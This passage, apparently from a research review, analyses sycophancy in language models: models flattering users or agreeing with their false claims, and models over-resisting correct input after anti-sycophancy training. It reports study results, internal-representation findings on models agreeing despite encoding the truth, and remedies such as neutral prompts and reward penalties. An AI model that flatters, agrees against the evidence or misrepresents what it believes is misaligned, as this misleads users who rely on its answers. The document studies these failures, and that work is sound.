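Crawford and Sobel's sender knows the state, so it can learn nothing about the state from the receiver's opinion. A language model, however, is often uncertain, and a user who disagrees with it may have a good reason.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 80% confident in A. The user, an independent source who is right 70% of the time, then says B. Bayes' rule divides the model's 4 to 1 odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which gives 1.71 to 1, so its confidence should fall to 63%. If it falls to 40% instead, 17 points of the fall are justified and the other 23 are sycophancy.

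The same calculation can justify changing the answer. If the source were right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch to B. Repeating the objection adds no new evidence. If the source is right 70% of the time, a model that treated its repeated objection as coming from a second, independent source would lower its confidence from 63% to 42% and switch without justification.

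The standard game can allow for this if both sides have some information, as in the yes-man example, where the worker's hint about the manager's opinion deserved a weight of one-third. But researchers then need to know how reliable the user is, which they can rarely tell from a prompt.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the need for a known right answer by checking a model's probabilities against each other. They ask the model for the initial probability of some outcome, such as a negotiation ending in agreement, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior these numbers imply and compare it with the probability the model gives after seeing the evidence.

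They then add an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. The third party serves as a control for the information that anyone's opinion might carry. The table shows how far the opinion moved the model's stated probability, in log-odds:

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra shift if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
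| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral (7B) | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | +1.16 |

Starting from 50%, an extra shift of 0.08 in log-odds raises the probability to 52%, and one of 1.16 raises it to 76%. GPT-4o mini still shifted about four-fifths as much when the opinion was someone else's. A test without this control would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. But the control may hide some sycophancy, because mentioning only one person's opinion can suggest that the user shares it.

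The comparison with the model's own posterior is harder to interpret. Even without an opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between stated and implied probabilities ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues regard the improvement as accidental. Their implied posterior also gives the user's opinion no weight, which is too strict a standard when the user knows something relevant.

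Shapira, Cheng and Orgad varied how reliable the source of an answer seemed. Models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate. They followed experts and textbooks more often than the user, and when the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, they more often sided with the source. The user still had some special influence, because models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from someone like a friend.

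A low sycophancy score can therefore reflect resistance to suggestions in general, including correct ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it just 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of the questions in this comparison, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

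Excessive updating on the user's view can also produce the same answers as a wish to please. If a model gives the user's view, μ, an undeserved weight of λ as evidence, its answer is (1 − λ)θ + λμ, the formula for proportional shading. The two explanations predict different answers when the audience or the user's apparent reliability changes.

### Whether the model still represents the right answer

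A strategic sender knows one thing and says another. Researchers have investigated whether this also describes language models by looking at the models' internal activity as they agree with a false claim.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared a model's agreement with false claims to its agreement with true ones, using simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6. For each behavior, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over examples of that behavior and subtracted the average over all other examples, which gave a direction associated with the behavior.

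In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the study's main model, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical. They began to diverge around layer 10 and were nearly unrelated by layer 25. So the model repeated the user's claim in both cases, but its internal activity differed between true claims and those it could recognize as false.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activity as it wrote. On average across layers, adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other behaviors they measured by at most about 1 point. The effects were less selective on harder questions about common misconceptions. These experiments show that a model can still contain information about the truth when it agrees with a falsehood, but not that it intends to deceive.

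Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, also looked for the internal origins of sycophancy. Their prompts varied a person's level of expertise and described it in either the first or the third person. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the effects of their intervention first appeared around layer 20, in line with Wang and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues' title describes sycophancy as an override of the truth. The subtitle of *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) goes further and refers to a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying.

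Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a link to ordinary updating instead. They looked for the weights in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that contributed most to sycophantic answers but little to normal ones. Setting 1,000 of these weights, out of billions in total, to zero made the models less sycophantic, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and hardly changed their performance on unrelated tasks.

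But the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when these sources would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70–85%, so sycophancy and updating from reliable sources seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

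These results are compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' findings. In their experiments, when a model agreed with a true claim, it already had the right answer and did not need to update. A model could retain information about the right answer while its general mechanism for updating replaces that answer with the user's. If so, the theory's distinction between what a sender believes and what it says may be too simple for a language model, which can contain evidence for both answers at once.

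This difference affects predictions about how each responds to incentives. Someone who misreports to gain approval should become more honest when approval no longer depends on the report, but a model that gives opinions too much weight would keep doing so until its developers changed the weighting.

### Agreement, praise and tone

In the standard game, the sender's bias is a single number and the receiver chooses a single action. But in one reply, an assistant can agree with a claim, praise the person who made it and adopt a reassuring tone, each to a different degree.

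Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the internal direction for praise was nearly unrelated to the directions for both kinds of agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 39 percentage points on average, while the largest change in the rate of agreement averaged 8 points. A developer could therefore reduce flattery and leave agreement with false claims mostly unchanged. But the study's more realistic tests covered only agreement, so the evidence about praise comes from artificial examples.

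Agreement may also take several forms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Their internal representations were more similar in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B, so a result about one model's internal structure may not apply to another.

Financial tasks provide a behavioral example. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, had models answer questions that required them to find information in company filings. They then either had the user contradict the correct answer or added personal preferences that pointed to a different one. On one of their tests, the accuracy of two models was:

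| Model | No pressure | User contradicts the answer | Preferences favor another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 44% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 was vulnerable to preferences and Opus 4.5 to contradiction, so no single value of λ could rank the two models. Ye and colleagues report a similar reversal between two public tests. Of the models each test covered, Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which measures how models respond to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice.

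Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at MIT distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which includes flattery and reassurance. In an experiment that LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy*, they are adjusting both kinds in an assistant's answers to study the effect on people's decisions. Numerical sycophancy corresponds closely to proportional shading. Verbal sycophancy need not change the estimate, although it could affect how much people trust it.

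Models of strategic advice can give each part of an assistant's reply its own bias. An assistant that praises every essay conveys no information through its praise, as in a babbling equilibrium, but its list of errors may still be accurate. The parts can be analyzed separately as long as one does not affect the sender's choice of another.

Training may link warmth and sycophancy, which a strategic sender could use as substitutes. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, the shading weight λ is φ/(χ + φ), where φ is the reader's taste for confirmation and χ is the reader's dislike of slant. With φ = 1 and χ = 4, λ is 0.2. If a kind tone made disagreement half as unpleasant, φ would fall to 0.5 and λ to 0.11, so warmth would reduce shading. But Ye and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer made them substantially more sycophantic.

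*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds that, among the components of sycophancy, people tend to view an assistant's excitement positively but not its obsequiousness. This makes it harder to infer from an overall rating whether users want more agreement.

### What experts count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and then surveyed 106 researchers in this and related fields. Of the respondents, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Respondents also rated 24 behaviors on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

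Individual experts disagreed widely. Differences between the behaviors accounted for only about 18% of the variation in single ratings. The rest came from differences between the experts and from inconsistencies in how they rated particular behaviors. The average ratings were nevertheless very reliable because so many people contributed to them:

| Behavior concerns | Expressed openly | Expressed subtly |
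|---|---|---|
| The user's claims or opinions | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| The user's traits or emotions | 1.15 | 0.14 |

Experts considered selective framing in favor of the user's opinion about as sycophantic as open agreement. This supports calling the replies in the fasting example sycophantic, since each could be true but one-sided. The experts were much less willing to apply the term to a deferential tone or to feedback that spares the user's feelings.

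The sender–receiver models in this comparison cover the first row of the table much better than the second. Existing research has a similar emphasis. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual error, and only one covered subtle deference to a user's abilities or character.

According to Ye and colleagues, a California bill, SB 1119, defines excessively sycophantic behavior by its effects, as behavior likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Under that definition, the same slanted answer could be excessively sycophantic toward a user who takes it at face value but harmless to one who knows how to correct for it.

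## Remedies the models suggest and how they have fared

Whether a remedy works depends partly on the form of the bias. Suppose the evidence points to 60, the user expects 40, and the assistant follows a mechanical rule. The table compares three simple remedies for an assistant with a constant bias and for one that shades toward the user's view:

| Remedy | Constant bias, b = 10 | Shading, λ = 0.2 |
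|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 56 |
| Hide the user's view, so that the assistant assumes a typical view of 55 | 70 | 59 |
| Ask again as someone who expects 80, and average the two answers | 70 | 60 |
| Subtract 10 from every answer | 60 | 46 |

Subtracting the same amount from every answer works only if the bias is constant. Hiding or varying the user's stated view helps only if the bias depends on that view.

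The average of 60 is exactly right because 40 and 80 are equally far from the truth. But asking twice also reveals the shading weight, λ. Changing the stated view from 40 to 80 moved the answer from 56 to 64, so λ is 8/40, or 0.2. The user can then work back to 60 from either answer. This assumes the stated views contain no real evidence, since otherwise part of the movement is justified.

### Neutral questions

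The theory predicts that neutral questions restore information, because a yes-man with no hint of the manager's opinion reports his finding honestly. The manager loses nothing by withholding that opinion, since they can combine it with the report afterward. The adviser still needs to know relevant facts about the user, such as an allergy.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, 24 percentage points lower than replies to statements. Scores were highest when the user sounded certain, as in "I am convinced that".

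The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the log-odds of a higher sycophancy score by 0.62. Having the model restate the user's claim as a question before answering lowered them by 0.97. Having a separate model write the question, so that the answering model never received the original statement, lowered them by 1.68. This ordering fits the theory, because the most effective remedy hid the user's opinion completely.

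The scoring may explain some of the difference between questions and statements. The criteria included excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question contains less to agree with. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became more accurate.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) used a simpler measure, asking 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. The study asked about both options in each decision, so a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement was 24 percentage points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

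The wording of a neutral question can also affect how often models agree. On average, the models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Listing both names first lowered this to 31%, while asking "Should I go with Luna?" raised it to 71%. A model that consistently preferred one name would say yes only to that name, or 50% of the time, so at 71% the models must often have approved both. It may be safer to ask which option is better without suggesting either.

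Another approach leaves the user's opinion in the prompt but has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) taught models to do this, which brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models they tested without making the models less responsive to evidence. A plain instruction to avoid sycophancy helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Like asking twice, this method suits a bias that depends on the user's view, because a constant bias would affect both answers and go unnoticed.

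### Opinions in wording and memory

A system can hide a user's opinion from a model only if it recognizes the opinion. In tests on financial questions, Zhao and colleagues had a second language model remove misleading user preferences before the main model saw them. On one set of questions about company filings, the preferences had cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83% to 24%, and filtering brought it back to 61%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy fell from 87% to 49% and recovered to 67%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery partly to the difficulty of spotting preferences in highly technical text.

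Asking a neutral question also helps less if the assistant remembers the user's views. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students and compared models' personal advice with and without a memory profile based on each student's conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

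Jain and colleagues also found that explanations of political topics reflected students' views more closely only when the model could accurately infer those views from the conversations. This fits the theory, since a sender has to know the receiver's view to slant its message toward it. But hiding opinions would not remove all the excess agreement, because even synthetic conversations unrelated to the user made Llama 4 Scout's personal advice 15% more agreeable.

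Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the effect of a user's profile on inappropriate agreement fell from about 7 percentage points to 2.4 when a long, unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the question. Someone else's profile made little difference. The researchers suggest that assistants might leave out profiles when a task calls for factual correction.

### Separate raters

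Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model rewards agreement less when its raters did not write the prompts, because those raters less often share the user's misconception. In the formula for yes-men with separate raters, λ = (1 − k)ρ, this remedy reduces ρ, the fraction of the user's error that the rater shares.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no one else appears to have tested it directly. Researchers could test it by showing the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to an independent rater, training a reward model on each set of choices, and comparing the two models' agreement reward gaps.

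The available evidence is indirect. In the Chatbot Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, where real users vote, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8% to 16.3% as the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high. In their HH-RLHF data, where crowd workers play the user, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. People may be less willing to accept correction on important matters when the problem is their own, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

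Independent raters may still take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated affirming replies about 9% higher in quality than critical ones, whether they discussed their own conflict or imagined being in someone else's. If imagining oneself as the user is enough to produce this preference, developers would need to ask independent raters to judge as outsiders.

AI judges are independent of the user, but their criteria can reward agreement. One set of criteria that Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated, for the value of social harmony, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Criteria that suppressed such values helped only a little. After training, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 36.9% with those criteria, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge.

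Separate raters can weaken a bias toward the user's view, but not a constant bias that most people share. If raters in general prefer confident answers, for example, it makes no difference which of them does the rating.

### A penalty on agreement

Developers could also correct the reward after collecting the ratings. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(ηr) over the agreeing answers the base model could give and m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers.

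Now subtract a penalty c from the reward of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−ηc), so training now multiplies the odds of agreement by

exp(−ηc) × m₁/m₀

Agreement does not rise if this factor is at most 1. Taking logarithms and solving for c gives the smallest penalty that is enough:

c = max{0, (1/η) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

If every agreeing answer has the same reward and every correcting answer has a reward Δ lower, then m₁/m₀ = exp(ηΔ). The smallest penalty is then Δ if Δ is positive, and zero otherwise. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.5 and η = 2, training raised the agreement rate from 20% to 40%. A penalty of 0.5 would keep it at 20%.

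When rewards differ within each group, the right penalty also depends on the optimization pressure. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, the average reward was 0.85 higher for agreement than for correction. The smallest penalty needed is 0.33 at η = 1 and zero at η = 2, because strong pressure already favors the excellent corrections.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement. It doesn't affect the relative odds of two agreeing answers or of two correcting answers, so training can still favor the clearer of the two. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a base model that agrees with a false belief 20% of the time will still do so after training.

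The penalty also requires a reliable way to tell which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Suppose that, in the 20% example, half of the agreeing answers endorse the belief openly and half do so only through selective framing. If the detector catches only the open ones, training raises the total agreement rate to 32%. Selectively framed answers rise from 10% to 23% of all answers, whereas training without the penalty would raise them to 20%. A penalty that relies on an imperfect detector can therefore reduce sycophancy overall but make the subtle kind more common than it would be with no penalty.

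Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This would keep agreement from rising on average, though it could still rise on some prompts. They have not tested either version in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. Such a signal can come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

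### Overcorrection

Developers can also train a model directly on examples of resisting users' opinions. An early study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), used synthetic examples to stop models from following users' incorrect opinions, including about simple addition. The method worked best after the researchers removed examples containing claims that the model could not judge. Such examples could teach a model to ignore users even when it has no better information.

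Later research found that this kind of training can make models too resistant to correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. When the user tentatively suggested the right answer, models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted it only 27–47% of the time. Models trained with the paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, accepted it 65–80% of the time.

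Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models for both kinds of error by challenging correct answers without evidence and responding to wrong answers with a reference note supporting the right one. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure made it give up correct answers 33 percentage points less often. But it also corrected its mistakes less often, by 54 points when the note had no source and 49 points when the user presented the note's contents as their own view.

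Ma and colleagues also trained the models on both skills together. This helped, but at least one skill did not improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Instructions against sycophancy can have the same side effect. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models instructions that mentioned only the user, and the models followed both users and reliable sources less often. In the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

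Making a model generally reluctant to change its answers is a poor remedy because the user's view often deserves some weight. In the earlier example, the user's objection should have lowered the model's confidence from 80% to 63%, so a model that stayed at 80% would be overconfident, even though it wasn't sycophantic.

One promising approach is to reward different skills separately. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, following the evidence provided, staying consistent, avoiding agreement for its own sake and being factually correct. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points in tests where the user suggested an answer in advance, although the training had not included such prompts.

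The effect of an objection also depends on how much the model can write before answering again. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), even an objection that gives no reason can help a model correct itself if the model has space to reason first. Tests that require very short answers may therefore make objections look more harmful than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

Parikh found a form of overcorrection in recent models. Of the 106 models, 35 agreed significantly less often when told "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked the neutral question. All 35 agreed with a plainly stated preference at least as often as they did when asked the neutral question. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 percentage points less often when the sentence ended in "right?" but 14 points more often when it ended in "maybe?".

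All these messages reveal which name the user prefers, so a model that had learned to discount users' preferences should have treated the messages more alike. The resistance seems to depend on the phrase "right?". Parikh points out that if developers used similar phrases in training, a test that relied on those phrases could make sycophancy look cured when it wasn't.

### Less preference optimization

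Prendergast showed that a firm may get more honest reports by dropping incentive pay. The closest equivalent in training is to lower the optimization pressure, η. In the 20% example, reducing η from 4 to 1 lowers the agreement rate from 65% to 29%, but no reduction can bring it below the base model's 20%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, however, reducing η from 2 to 1 would raise agreement from 8% to 26%.

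Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. They found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Even base models moved toward an answer the user suggested in the prompt, as in "I think the answer is B". But when the user objected to a model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answer, while models with further training gave it up more often.

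Less preference optimization would therefore leave the first kind in place and would not always reduce the second. In the Tülu 3 models, giving in to objections was most common after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, giving in to objections increased at every stage.

Later training also made the models less likely to change their answers in response to a suggestion in the prompt. Cutting back on that training could therefore make a model easier to sway with a suggestion, even if it became harder to sway with an objection.

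### Warnings, facts and checking

Other remedies are meant to change how users respond. In the two-state example with q = 0.5, a naive user who learned the true value of q from a warning would lower their confidence after the AI agreed with them from 95% to the correct 80%, but would still make the same choice.

An exaggerated warning could make users too skeptical. If the true sycophantic share were 0.25 but a warning led the user to believe it was 0.75, the user would be only 75% confident after the assistant agreed, when 87% was justified. The warning also has to suit the kind of bias. "This assistant's estimates are 10 points too high" is enough for a constant bias. For sycophancy, each user needs to know how far the answer has probably moved toward their own view, which varies with the model and the question.

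No published experiment seems to have tested such a warning. Conlon and Schwardmann found greater convergence among frequent AI users, but this is only weak evidence that a warning would work, because those users may differ from others in ways besides their knowledge of sycophancy.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, restricting the chatbot to true facts did not eliminate delusional spirals, because the chatbot could still choose facts that suited the user. Requiring it to present the best evidence on both sides would address this selection more directly. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made people more willing to accept critical information, so an assistant may be able to drop the flattery without becoming less persuasive.

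More checking helps only if users also check answers they expected. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, checking all answers equally often would replace sycophancy with some exaggeration. Removing rewards for agreement from training would not be enough, because the company would still have an incentive to avoid checks.
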